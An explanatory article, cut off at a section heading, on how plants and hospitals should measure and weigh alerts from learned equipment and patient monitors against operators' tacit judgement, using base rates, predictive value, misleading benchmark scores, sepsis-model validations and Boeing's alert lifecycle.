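# How much weight to give learned AI monitors against operator judgement

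## The decision when a monitor and an operator disagree

Factories, railways, power stations and hospitals rely on monitors, which are devices or programs that automatically watch equipment, a process or a patient and raise alerts. Engineers fit a learned monitor to past data instead of writing every rule by hand. Its alerts sometimes conflict with the judgement of people who know the equipment at first hand. Suppose a learned monitor flags a cooling-water pump in a chemical plant because its vibration no longer resembles that of earlier months. The technician who has run the pump for eleven years listens to it, rests a hand on the bearing housing and says it is fine. Somebody has to decide whether to stop the pump, open it, order a bearing or leave it alone. Stopping a healthy pump wastes labour and production, but running a failing one may wreck it and halt the process it cools.

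The monitor raises the alert. The operator (in medicine, the clinician) runs or maintains the equipment and knows it first-hand. The reviewer decides what to do with the monitor's output and the operator's view, and on a night shift the reviewer may also be the operator. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a pump manufacturer whose customer-service team does the reviewing. The team's electricians, mechatronic engineers and data analysts work together on sensor data from customers' sites, and they often consult the customer before acting. Herrmann also discusses having one supervisor approve the steps that follow from alerts on a whole series of machines. The plant operators he interviewed doubted that such a supervisor would have the experience that comes from daily maintenance.

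Monitor and operator can each suspect a fault or not, which gives the reviewer four possible situations.

| | Operator suspects a fault | Operator suspects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor flags** | Both flag | Only the monitor flags (the pump above) |
| **Monitor is silent** | Only the operator flags | Neither flags |

When the monitor and the operator both flag a case, the reviewer's decision is usually easy. However, their agreement is weaker evidence if the operator looked only after seeing the alert, because people tend to follow automated output (automation bias).

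*Process industry disrupted* (Vegter, Blok and Wesselink, 2025) describes a case in which only the monitor flagged a problem. A new data-analytic tool emailed a senior operator at a pharmaceutical plant, who was in another building, that the acidity (pH) of a batch was drifting. The regular monitoring screen showed nothing noticeable, but he went to check and fixed the problem early.

Cases that only the operator flags also need a route to the reviewer, which a plant can easily forget to build. An alert opens a work order automatically, but a technician may mention a concern only to colleagues. In the workflow that Herrmann derives from the pump manufacturer, either side can open a check. People then consult the data and inspect the plant, and depending on how sure they are, they start a repair, only prepare one, or reject it as unnecessary. Preparing a repair deserves more use than a yes-or-no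 view of the disagreement suggests, because the reviewer can order the bearing and book the crew while the pump keeps running.

The hardest case to learn from is when neither the monitor nor the operator suspects a fault, because staff then rarely open the machine to check. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025) reports a trial on railway point machines, the motorised units that move the rails at a junction. A learned monitor classified 178 movements recorded in the field as showing friction or an obstacle, and experts later confirmed every one. According to the paper, though, nobody can know in revenue service whether the monitor is missing an anomaly.

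### Kinds of monitor

A mechanical trip responds to one physical quantity and uses no software. In one classic design for steam turbines, a spring holds a small weight inside the shaft. If the shaft turns too fast, the weight overcomes the spring, strikes a lever and releases the valve that cuts off the steam.

A fixed-threshold alarm sounds when one measured quantity crosses a limit someone has set, and it leaves the action to a person. At Herrmann's pump manufacturer, those limits come from experience with earlier malfunctions. The senior operator whom Vegter and colleagues interviewed disliked that his pH alarm sounds only once the value has fallen below the limit. He would rather be alerted while the value is still falling.

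A physics-based model calculates what the equipment should be doing and compares that with the sensor readings. For a pump, the manufacturer's performance curve gives the expected flow at a given speed and pressure, so a shortfall points to wear or a leak. Engineers can dispute the model's results using their own knowledge of the equipment. At the chemical plant in the study by Vegter and colleagues, a manager also judged data-driven tools on physical grounds, objecting that earlier big-data work there had produced physically impossible results.

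Engineers fit a learned anomaly detector to past data, mostly from normal running, and it flags departures from that pattern. It doesn't need equations for the pump or a list of its faults. The pump manufacturer added such a detector to catch problems that its threshold rules missed. When the technicians and analysts there understand why the detector flagged something, they write a new rule into the older software, where the reason for an alarm is easier to see. The method's weakness is that a departure from the past may not be a fault. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a deployment in electricity production where most false positives came from conditions unlike the training data.

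A forecaster of remaining life estimates how long a part will last. *In-Situ Fault Detection of Submerged Pump Impellers Using Encapsulated Accelerometers* (2025) associates this task with predictive maintenance, in which models fitted to data predict failures and estimate the lifespans of components. The data requirements are stricter for a forecaster than for a detector. To learn how a bearing behaves in its last weeks, a forecaster generally needs records of bearings that ran until they failed, and a well-run plant tries to prevent such failures.

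### From sensor readings to an alert

The pump's alert began as a stream of numbers. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025) uses five such streams: vibration, temperature, flow, pressure and motor current. Software typically cuts the stream into short windows and computes a few features from each, such as the strength of the vibration in the frequency band affected by bearing damage. According to the impeller paper, simple detectors with good features can match or beat deep learning in many industrial applications, particularly where a fault affects a specific band. Good features also help the reviewer. In the electricity deployment, operational teams made decisions faster because they could read the features as stand-ins for physical causes.

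The detector then turns the features into a score, a single number for how unusual the window is. The simplest version divides the reading's distance from the normal average by the standard deviation. If a pump usually vibrates at 2.0 millimetres per second with a standard deviation of 0.2, a reading of 2.8 scores 4. A common deep-learning version is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and rebuild signals from healthy machines. It rebuilds unfamiliar signals badly, so the size of the error serves as the score.

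A score becomes an alert when it crosses a threshold, and people choose the threshold or the rule that sets it. The industrial-pump paper combined fixed limits from domain knowledge with adaptive limits at the 95th percentile. One in twenty past readings will be above their 95th percentile even if nothing was ever wrong. The paper reports accuracy of around 99 to 100 per cent for one of its classifiers, but the labels came from those limits and the critical alerts were synthetic, so the figure mostly shows that the classifier can reproduce the limits and is weak evidence that it can detect real faults.

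Other plants rank the scores instead of sounding an alarm for each. In the electricity deployment, experts get a daily report of the most critical deviations. A pump that triggers an alert in one plant could therefore be well down the list in another plant with identical readings. A reviewer who sees only the word "anomaly" can't tell whether the score barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it, and should ask for the number. The absence of an alert from one detector is also only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The impeller study started from the hypothesis that some models, but not all, will detect any given distinguishable anomaly.

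### Kinds of maintenance and the time a warning leaves

The value of an alert also depends on how the plant maintains its equipment. The simplest policy to organise is maintenance on failure, in which staff run a part until it breaks. This suits a light bulb, or a pump with a spare beside it. Under calendar maintenance, staff replace parts after a set time or number of running hours. According to WBDG, a web guide to building design and upkeep, this policy is based on the assumption that statistics can predict failure for individual machines well enough for staff to replace parts in time.

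For some parts that assumption fails badly. WBDG also reproduces a test in which engineers ran thirty identical ball bearings to failure. The lives varied so widely that the guide rules out any effective time-based strategy. These were test machines, moreover, and a plant with changing loads and uneven lubrication can hardly expect less scatter. (A filter that clogs at a steady rate is another matter.)

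Condition-based maintenance is therefore done only when evidence from the part itself shows a need for it. NASA's maintenance guide (2008) covers the usual techniques, including vibration analysis, infrared thermography, ultrasonic listening and the analysis of lubricant for wear particles. Predictive maintenance schedules the work from a forecast of when the part will fail. Few plants choose one policy for everything. NASA's *Reliability Centered Maintenance* sets out a method for choosing among the policies, with the aim of finding the best mix.

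Condition-based and predictive maintenance depend on the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the failure. Engineers call this the P-F interval, for potential failure and functional failure. Reliamag's *P-F Curve Fundamentals* traces the idea to a 1978 maintenance guide, which used it to set how often to test and inspect. Maintenance World lists heat, vibration, smell and cracking among the possible first signs, and gives the example of a bearing that warms up before it seizes.

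Reliabilityweb illustrates the interval with a pump that must deliver at least 100 gallons. At 105 gallons the pump still does its job, but it is close enough to the minimum to count as a potential failure. If nobody corrects the deterioration, delivery drops below 100 gallons and the pump has functionally failed, even though it is still moving water.

This distinction can resolve part of the disagreement over the cooling-water pump. A technician who says "it's fine" may mean that the pump delivers what the process needs, while the monitor's alert may mark a change that will matter in six weeks. Both can be correct, so it helps if the reviewer asks the technician what he means by "fine" before weighing his judgement against the alert.

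The length of the interval also determines how long the plant can deliberate. If this type of fault takes two months to develop, the reviewer can order an oil sample and look again on Friday, but if it takes two hours, the reviewer has to choose between stopping now and accepting the risk. Inspections have to be frequent enough to catch the fault, since a monthly round will often miss one that develops fully in ten days.

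### The basic measures

The table of four situations records who flagged a fault, but the reviewer needs a few measures to judge who was right. The hit rate is the share of real faults that a monitor or an operator flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that the same monitor or operator flags. Neither rate is much use alone. For example, a monitor that flagged every pump every day would have a perfect hit rate.

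The base rate is the share of all monitored cases in which the fault is present. It affects the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that point to a real fault and the measure a maintenance crew notices most. If the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, the positive predictive value falls as faults become rarer, because healthy machines then account for a larger share of the alerts. In the railway trial, 178 out of 178 cases were confirmed, which gives a positive predictive value of 100 per cent in that sample, but the hit rate in service remains unknown.

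The likelihood ratio measures the weight of a signal by how much more probable the signal is when the fault is present than when it is absent. For an alert, it is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, so a monitor that flags nine in ten faulty pumps and one in ten healthy ones gives alerts with a likelihood ratio of nine. The absence of an alert also has a likelihood ratio, which is below one for any useful monitor, and so does a technician's report that the pump is fine. The reviewer can therefore, in principle, compare the monitor and the technician on one scale, but plants seldom keep the records needed to show how often a particular technician's all-clear has been correct.

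### Tacit judgement

The technician may be able to say little more than "it sounds right" when asked why the pump is fine. Tacit judgement here means skilled judgement whose grounds the person cannot fully put into words. The term tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that people know more than they can tell.

Böhle, Milkau and Rose (1992), in *Computerized manufacturing and sensory perception*, complained that Polanyi and other writers had left the idea of tacit knowledge vague, and studied it among skilled machine-tool workers. These workers found defects by the sound of the machine, though one said that what he heard "cannot be precisely described and measured". Another used a gauge only to confirm what he had already felt with his hands. They insisted that even two identical machines have their own peculiarities. When manufacturers enclosed the newer computer-controlled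 machines in casings, the workers listened harder, and one estimated that he did 60 per cent of his monitoring by ear and at most 30 per cent by sight. Their superiors agreed that hearing tool wear still mattered.

Plant operators lost some of their direct contact with the work when it moved to screens. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, revisits Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of workplaces that were adopting computers. Workers in a paper mill who had judged pulp by feel and smell now had to judge it from data. At first they felt they could no longer see or touch their work, and Zuboff found a "blunt mistrust of the electronic data". One operator complained that you have to know what a number means before you can learn to trust the technology.

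Interviews like these show that operators rely on such judgement and are confident in it, but not that it is accurate, and some people who work with them doubt that it is. An engineer at the chemical plant told Vegter and colleagues that one should never take an operator's word. He thought four or five people in a shift of thirty really understood the process, while the rest reasoned from past experience with the equipment. He was not neutral, since he also thought that operators at the control panel should change nothing during normal operation.

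A learned monitor's alerts often come with no better explanation than the technician's judgement. The head of data analytics at the pharmaceutical plant summed up her models' output as "this process needs your attention but I can't tell you why". A reviewer who dismisses the technician because he cannot explain himself would, to be consistent, have to dismiss many of the alerts too. For both, the better evidence is a record of earlier calls, compared with what the crew found when they opened the machine.

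## Measuring what an alert is worth

A plant can start that record for its monitor before anybody acts on an alert. Engineers connect the monitor to live data and let it run for several months without showing its alerts to the maintenance crew, because people who act on alerts change the outcomes that the engineers want to compare with the alerts. Hospitals call this silent mode. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a monitor for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in this way over 198,494 hospital visits before their hospitals considered using it. For machines whose failure could hurt someone, and only for those, an engineer outside the crew can read the alerts and step in.

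Before the run starts, the engineers should write down what they will count. A fault should mean damage someone found in the machine, since a work order shows only that somebody suspected damage. They also need a rule for what counts as one alert. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) treats an unbroken stretch above the threshold as one false alert, however long it lasts, if no failure follows within a set horizon. This suits a crew that inspects a machine once per alarm. The horizon should come from the P-F interval. If a bearing fault takes two months to develop, an alert eight months before the failure was probably a coincidence.

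Engineers should also choose the threshold on one stretch of data and measure the monitor's performance on a later one. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) describes tests on a naval compressed-air system in which researchers varied the threshold between 1.5 and 10.5 and found a good balance between detection and false alarms at 7.5 to 9. They warn that a badly chosen value can produce too many false positives. Engineers who pick the best threshold and report its results on the same data will therefore overstate the monitor's performance.

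During the run, evaluators log the time and score of every alert, then send someone to inspect the machine. They also inspect some machines the monitor did not flag, because they can't calculate the hit rate from the alerts alone.

### Ten thousand pump-weeks

In an invented example, a plant watches 200 cooling-water pumps for 50 weeks, or 10,000 pump-weeks. Faults occur in 100 of those pump-weeks, each on a different pump. The monitor has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

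| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| **No alert** | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The monitor flags 80 of the 100 faults. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 healthy pump-weeks, which is 495. So 80 of its 575 alerts are real faults, a positive predictive value of 13.9 per cent, and the crew opens about seven pumps for every fault it finds.

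The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. It is 80 divided by 5, or 16, so an alert is quite strong evidence, but the odds of a fault were only 1 to 99 before it. Multiplying them by 16 gives 16 to 99, a probability of 13.9 per cent. Someone who hears that the monitor "catches 80 per cent of faults" may think an alert is 80 per cent likely to be right. A technician's opinion would move the odds further, as a later section shows.

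With faults this rare, the plant gains more by cutting false alarms than by catching the remaining faults. A perfect hit rate would raise the positive predictive value to only 16.8 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 44.7 per cent.

Whether 13.9 per cent is good enough depends on money and risk. *Assessing the Benefits of Advanced Analytics on Maintenance Processes and Costs* (Hall, 2019), a presentation by a data-science director at Boeing, compares the cost of inspections that find nothing with the cost of unscheduled maintenance that a warning could have avoided. If opening a pump costs $300 and catching a fault early saves $5,000, then at that rate the plant spends about $2,200 per fault found, and the alerts pay for themselves. They would lose money if early detection saved only $1,500. Hall adds that the ability to act is key, so a correct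 alert that arrives too late for any repair should be counted as saving nothing.

The number of faults limits how precisely the plant can estimate these figures. If the monitor flags 80 of 100 faults, its hit rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 71 to 87 per cent. If it flags 16 of 20, the hit rate is the same but the interval widens to about 58 to 92 per cent. Dutta and colleagues calculated the minimum sample they needed in advance, and a plant should do the same, even if it finds that it has too few pumps and must pool its records with other sites.

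The unit of counting can change the result even more. Suppose the engineers count pumps instead of pump-weeks and ask whether the monitor flagged each pump at least once in the year. If false alarms strike at random, the monitor will flag about 92 of the 100 healthy pumps and 98 of the 100 faulty ones. The positive predictive value rises to 52 per cent, even though the alerts are the same and nearly every pump counts as flagged. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster on a few machines, which would reduce the effect, but a vendor who quotes a value "per asset" should still have to give the value per alert.

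### Why published scores mislead

Machine-learning researchers call the positive predictive value "precision" and the hit rate "recall". They often combine the two in an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if either measure is very low. In many papers on sensor data, they also apply a rule called point adjustment before calculating the score. This rule credits a detector with every point in an anomaly if it flagged at least one of them.

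There is a sensible reason for point adjustment. A fault usually lasts for many readings, and *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains the idea that one alert during the fault may be enough for a timely reaction. But the added credit also makes false alarms count for too little in the score. For example, if 10,000 hours of data contain one fault that lasts 500 hours, a worthless detector that flags one hour in every hundred at random will flag about 5 hours inside the fault and 95 outside, for a precision of 5 per cent and a recall of 1 per cent. Point adjustment then credits the detector with all 500 hours of the fault, which raises precision to 84 per cent, recall to 100 per cent and F1 to 0.91.

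Real results show the same inflation. In one example from the 2022 evaluation, point adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 for the same predictions. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) credits Kim and colleagues with showing in 2022 that random scores could match the best published detectors under this rule. He also obtained an F1 of 0.891 from random numbers on artificial data. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports the metric, but warns that it can overestimate performance and includes a stricter measure beside it.

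A better score for a plant credits each detected fault once but counts false alarms before any adjustment. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite score of this kind for cases where a warning at any point during the anomaly is enough. The random detector above would score about 0.1 on this measure.

Buyers will also see the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC doesn't depend on the base rate or on any threshold, it is convenient for comparing models but nearly useless for predicting a crew's workload.

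AUC is also unstable when a test set contains very few faults. Lyu ran detectors with no skill on 250 recorded signals, each with a single anomaly. One random attempt reached at least 90 per cent of the best real detector's AUC on only 4 per cent of the signals. When he kept the best of 41 random attempts, that share rose to 60 per cent. With measures built on precision and recall, it was only about 8 per cent. Similarly, developers try many settings and report the one that did best, so a buyer should ask how many they tried.

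*Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (Risca, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 99.46 out of 100 for a system that monitors an industrial loom. The record covers about 260,000 events but only three anomalous episodes. A monitor that catches half of all faults would catch all three one time in eight. The system's four detectors individually scored 97.71, 45.77, 11.64 and 7.64. A score of 7.64 means that the detector nearly always ranked normal events as more suspicious than anomalous ones, but with only three episodes it is hard to tell whether the detector was bad or unlucky. The researchers obtained these figures after adding a rule to suppress alerts while the loom was idle.

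Readers also can't tell from the 99.46 figure how many alerts the weavers would get. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 260,000 events would produce some 2,600 false alerts. Risca and colleagues call their results preliminary. The results are a fair demonstration that the parts work together on one machine, but they can't support a promised hit rate on another. To assess such a promise, a buyer needs to know how many separate faults and machines the test included, and how many false alerts there were per machine per week at the threshold the vendor recommends.

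### Outside tests of the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have an unusually full record of outside tests of a learned monitor already in wide use. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A team at the University of Michigan published an external test in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63, flagged 33 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and was right in 12 per cent of its alerts (its positive predictive value).

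Epic had reported better figures. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers, who objected to the company's definition of sepsis but did not accuse it of a mistake in its analysis. The definition relied on billing codes and, in his view, did not match what matters to patients. A pump vendor who counts every replaced bearing as a fault could produce the same kind of gap.

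Those results are for the first version of Epic's model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. With the threshold set at each site to give a hit rate of 60 per cent, the positive predictive value was 13 to 26 per cent, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the first version.

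Their results also show the effect of the base rate. The site with the best AUC, 0.92, had a positive predictive value of 20 per cent. Another site had an AUC of only 0.85 but a positive predictive value of 26 per cent, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the visits tested there. The score that gave a 60 per cent hit rate was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a monitor may perform quite differently at a plant that copies its threshold from a sister plant.

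The researchers had to leave some patients out because the developer advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count is missing. At the Michigan site, this removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases. Counting those patients as missed lowers the hit rate there from 60 to about 42 per cent. Plants face the same choice over pumps whose sensors were offline when the fault developed. They should report the hit rate both with those pumps excluded and with them counted as missed, since pumps still fail when their sensors are offline.

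In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the sepsis model silently at a group of three hospitals, without retraining it, and evaluated the same data in two ways. The model had an AUC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5 per cent when they used each patient's highest score, or about six false alerts for each true one. When they evaluated each prediction separately, allowing eight hours for sepsis to develop, the AUC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was 4 per cent, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

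The researchers argue that the count per patient is biased as well as different. For patients who developed sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and discarded any earlier false alerts. For the others, it used the highest score from the whole stay. When the researchers simulated a common remedy, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, apparently because early false alerts silenced later true ones. Engineers should therefore test a monitor with the muting rules the crew will use. The study is a preprint from one hospital group, and retraining would probably have improved the results, but the gap between the two counts appeared in the same data.

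The result also depends on how the fault is defined. Dutta and colleagues checked the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, between 1.2 and 2.9 per cent of visits counted as sepsis, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

These percentages don't carry over to a plant, because a pump has a narrower range of normal behaviour than a patient, and a crew can open a bearing and inspect it, while doctors still disagree about where sepsis begins. The arithmetic of rare faults still applies unchanged, as does the warning about labels. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis only where clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that nobody treated could not count as a miss. They also note that an alert may have prompted some of those orders, which would then have helped the alert count as correct.

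### Outcomes that a repair hides

Suppose the crew replaces the bearing in the cooling-water pump after an alert, and the pump keeps running. The alert may have prevented a failure, or the old bearing may have had two good years left. Once the old bearing is scrapped, the fact that the pump still runs is equally consistent with both possibilities.

If an alert counts as true only when a failure follows, an alert that leads to a successful repair is counted as false. This rule works on records from before anyone acted on the alerts, but it fails once the crew trusts the monitor enough to act on them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the equivalent problem in hospitals, where doctors who respond to a prediction change the predicted outcome.

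Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the effect using a published hospital model. They altered the records as if clinicians had treated more of the flagged patients and the treatment had worked. The model's measured AUC fell sharply, although its predictions had not changed. In further simulations, a rise of 16 percentage points in the share of patients treated made the observed positive predictive value about 65 per cent lower than its true value. A manager who took such figures at face value might switch off a monitor whose scores had fallen because its alerts led to successful treatment.

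One measure that avoids this problem is the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that are healthy. It stays accurate as long as staff change their behaviour only in response to alerts. But it is not very informative when faults are rare. In the pump example it is 99.8 per cent, and a monitor that never raised an alert would score 99 per cent.

Ansari and colleagues discuss withholding the model's output for some randomly chosen patients, which would show what happens when nobody intervenes. They object that this may put patients at risk once the model is part of normal care. The objection is weaker for some equipment in a plant. If a pump has a standby and its failure would harm nobody, the reviewer can leave a random one in ten alerts alone and watch what happens, but should not do this with a pump that cools a reactor.

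Their own proposal is to estimate statistically how much the interventions changed the outcomes and then correct the measures. This recovered the true values in simulation, but it assumes that the analysts know every factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. It also covers only a single prediction per patient so far, so it isn't ready for a pump that a monitor scores every week.

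The cheapest remedy is to open the removed part and inspect it. Finding a cracked race in a bearing supports the alert, while finding no damage counts against it. The technician should measure and photograph any damage, ideally without knowing whether an alert prompted the removal. The inspection doesn't show when the bearing would have failed, but it provides partial evidence about an outcome that would otherwise be missing.

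When a crew opens a machine and finds nothing wrong, aviation calls the result "no fault found". Pelham (2020), in *What are the safety implications of no fault found?*, points out that the original report may have been wrong, or the maintainer may have missed a real fault and returned a faulty machine to service. These cases therefore shouldn't all be recorded as false alarms. Their rate is also uncertain. Different methods of classifying maintenance work orders put it at between 7 and 20 per cent, and together they marked 23.7 per cent of the orders, so they didn't all pick the same ones.

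If inspectors in the pump example recognise nine in ten of the faults they look at, they confirm 72 of the 80 true alerts and write "no fault found" on the other 8, which are then counted with the 495 false alarms. The measured positive predictive value drops only from 13.9 to 12.5 per cent, but eight faulty pumps go back into service recorded as having no fault. The plant can catch some of these mistakes by keeping each "no fault found" case open for one P-F interval. If the same fault then appears, the plant changes the record to a true alert and a missed diagnosis.

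### Counting the faults that the monitor missed

Crews discover false alerts when they respond to them, but to find missed faults, someone has to inspect pumps that raised no alert. In the example, 20 of the 9,425 pump-weeks without an alert contain a fault, or about one in 471. At that rate, inspectors choosing pumps at random would need about 4,700 inspections to find ten faults. At two hours each, that would occupy one technician for around five years.

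A smaller sample can give false reassurance. If the plant inspected 575 silent pump-weeks, as many as it had alerts, it would expect to find just over one fault and would have a 28 per cent chance of finding none. Finding none would give the plant almost no indication of whether the monitor misses 5 faults or 25.

The plant should investigate every pump failure that occurs without an alert. Counting only these failures understates the misses if scheduled maintenance or an observant technician catches other faults first, so the plant should count those repairs too. Inspectors can also concentrate on pumps without alerts whose scores are just under the threshold. If half the missed faults were among the top 5 per cent of scores without alerts, checking those 471 pump-weeks would find ten faults. These checks would not find faults that leave the score unchanged, so the plant also needs to inspect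 a small random sample of pumps without alerts to avoid overlooking such faults.

Engineers can seed faults to create cases with a known answer instead of searching for them. They fit a damaged bearing to a test pump, misalign a shaft or starve a seal, and see whether the monitor responds. If the monitor flagged 40 of 50 seeded faults, they could place its hit rate between roughly 67 and 89 per cent, with a tiny fraction of the inspection effort a search would take.

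This hit rate covers only the faults that somebody thought of seeding. A notch cut with a grinder may look nothing like six months of slow wear, and artificial faults in software are even less realistic. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) tested detectors on building energy data by inserting ten types of synthetic event into records from 12 meters. Gaps in the data were easy to observe, but several of the types that depended on timing or context remained difficult, so the overall score depended partly on the mix of events. The paper acknowledges that this test does not measure detection of real equipment faults or even of meter failures.

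Replaying past failures comes closer. Engineers run the sensor history from before past breakdowns through the monitor as if it were live, and note whether an alert came and how early. The faults are real and the method costs little, but it needs breakdowns that the sensors recorded and that were not in the monitor's training data. A well-run plant has few breakdowns, and those tend to be severe because the crew caught the milder faults first. Even with genuine run-to-failure records, someone must choose how close to failure a machine has to be for its data to count as high-risk. In the same 2026 paper, which labelled data from simulated jet engines this way, the measured performance changed with the cut-off.

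A sensible plant will use all of these methods and report their results separately. Seeded faults can show early on that a monitor misses a fault such as cavitation, and replays can show how much warning it gives. Random inspection is too expensive to use for estimating the hit rate on rare faults, but it is the only one of these methods that can find a kind of fault nobody expected.

### Boeing's alert lifecycle

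Measuring one monitor on one fleet of pumps takes a lot of work, and some companies maintain thousands of alerts. In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (2025), Sindewald, Latini and Rice describe how Boeing approaches this for aircraft. They think people often measure alerts too early or not at all, and they choose the measure according to the alert's age.

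During burn-in, just after an alert is released, they recommend watching the alert rate, the number of alerts per flight cycle across the fleet. An unexpectedly high or low rate is visible within weeks. Formal performance reports can wait, because airlines may not be acting on the alerts yet. The length of the burn-in depends on how often alerts and faults should occur. Optimization begins when users start to act on the alert and send complaints and suggestions. Engineers then adjust the alert and use its lead time to decide whether to move the calculation onto the aircraft, where it can run without waiting for data to reach the ground.

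Steady state follows once use has levelled off. At this stage, the three authors would measure effectiveness, meaning how well the alert prevents the event it targets. Stagnation starts when the alert rate or use of the alert falls significantly, which should prompt a review. The last stage is retirement, which they call obsolescence.

Sindewald and colleagues' scheme is useful mainly because it stops people from judging an alert on its first two weeks. Its weak point is how it selects steady-state alerts to examine, which is by measuring engagement. They assume that an alert performs well if users usually accept it and complete the work, and badly if users reject it or let it expire. Only the lowest performers get a detailed check of precision and recall.

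This is a reasonable way to ration effort, because calculating precision and recall requires records of removed parts that are often hard to obtain. But it can single out the wrong alert for examination, as two invented examples show. The first alert calls for cleaning a filter, which takes ten minutes. The crew accepts it 95 per cent of the time, although the filter is clean on nine visits out of ten. The second correctly warns of valve wear, but the crew rejects half of these warnings because no spare valve is in stock. Boeing's method would examine the valve alert and leave the filter alert alone. Boeing does allow for inventory shortages and missing data that make an alert look worse than it is, but not for factors that make one look better.

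Outside evidence also suggests that acceptance rates depend on more than the quality of the alerts. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review of AI in healthcare, reports that users accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. An accurate alert could therefore have a lower acceptance rate because the crew receives too many others. People may also accept alerts uncritically, which a later section discusses. Acceptance rates leave out faults that trigger no alert, so an alert that catches only one fault in five can still be accepted every time.

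Sindewald and colleagues promise quantitative work but offer no numbers yet to show that accepted alerts are better. A plant can run its own test. Each quarter, it can randomly draw thirty completed jobs from the alerts with the highest acceptance and thirty inspections from those with the lowest, ordering any inspection the crew had declined. If crews find real damage much more often in the first group, acceptance is a fair guide at that site. If the two groups look alike, the plant should stop using acceptance to decide what to check. Either way, the software should record acceptance and findings in separate fields, because a crew can complete a job without finding damage.

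### When to measure again and when to retire an alert

A measurement describes the equipment and the model as they were during the test. Sindewald and colleagues would review an alert after any change to the component's design, the system's configuration or the monitoring software. They also expect learned models to drift, and advise deciding early how much drift to tolerate. Plants should also review alerts after changes in how they run the equipment, because such changes caused most of the false positives in the electricity deployment described earlier.

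Regular checks are still necessary because no single event marks a gradual change. Dutta and colleagues recalculated their model's performance every week and detected no drift in almost six months. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk model in the US Veterans Health Administration, found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 and treated the pandemic period separately as one of sudden drift. It recommends regular audits. A yearly audit would have been enough from 2016 to 2019 but could have come many months late in 2020. A plant therefore needs scheduled checks and a list of events that trigger extra ones.

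Small batches of alerts give unreliable estimates of predictive value. If the true positive predictive value is 13.9 per cent, 100 alerts should contain about 14 real faults, but chance alone will often make the count as low as 11 or as high as 17. A batch with 11 is therefore no reason to retrain the monitor, though one with 7 or fewer would be unusual enough to investigate.

Sindewald and colleagues would retire an alert if it still fails its minimum requirements after a defined period, if a design change has removed the fault it detects, if new onboard monitoring replaces it, or if the data it needs is no longer available. They want a technical board to make the decision and record the reason, so that a later team doesn't build the same alert again. They warn that keeping obsolete alerts tires operators and teaches them to distrust the rest.

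Their example is a valve that regulates engine air temperature on the Boeing 737 MAX. It failed mainly because a seal in the actuator tore, and engineers built an alert that detected the early signs. The supplier then modified the valve, which greatly reduced the failures. The alert was no longer needed on modified valves but was still useful on old ones, so Boeing has been suppressing it for airlines that report having made the change, a process that has taken many years and continues. A plant that rebuilds its pumps one at a time will likewise have to retire an alert pump by pump.

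An alert can stop being worth its cost when faults become rarer, even if the monitor is as accurate as before. Suppose better lubrication cuts the faults in the pump example from 100 to 10. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, the monitor now produces 8 true alerts and about 500 false ones, a positive predictive value of 1.6 per cent. For each fault it finds, the crew opens 63 pumps and spends about $19,000 to save $5,000. Before retiring the alert, the engineers can try a higher threshold and measure again.

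## How learned monitors fail differently from mechanical ones

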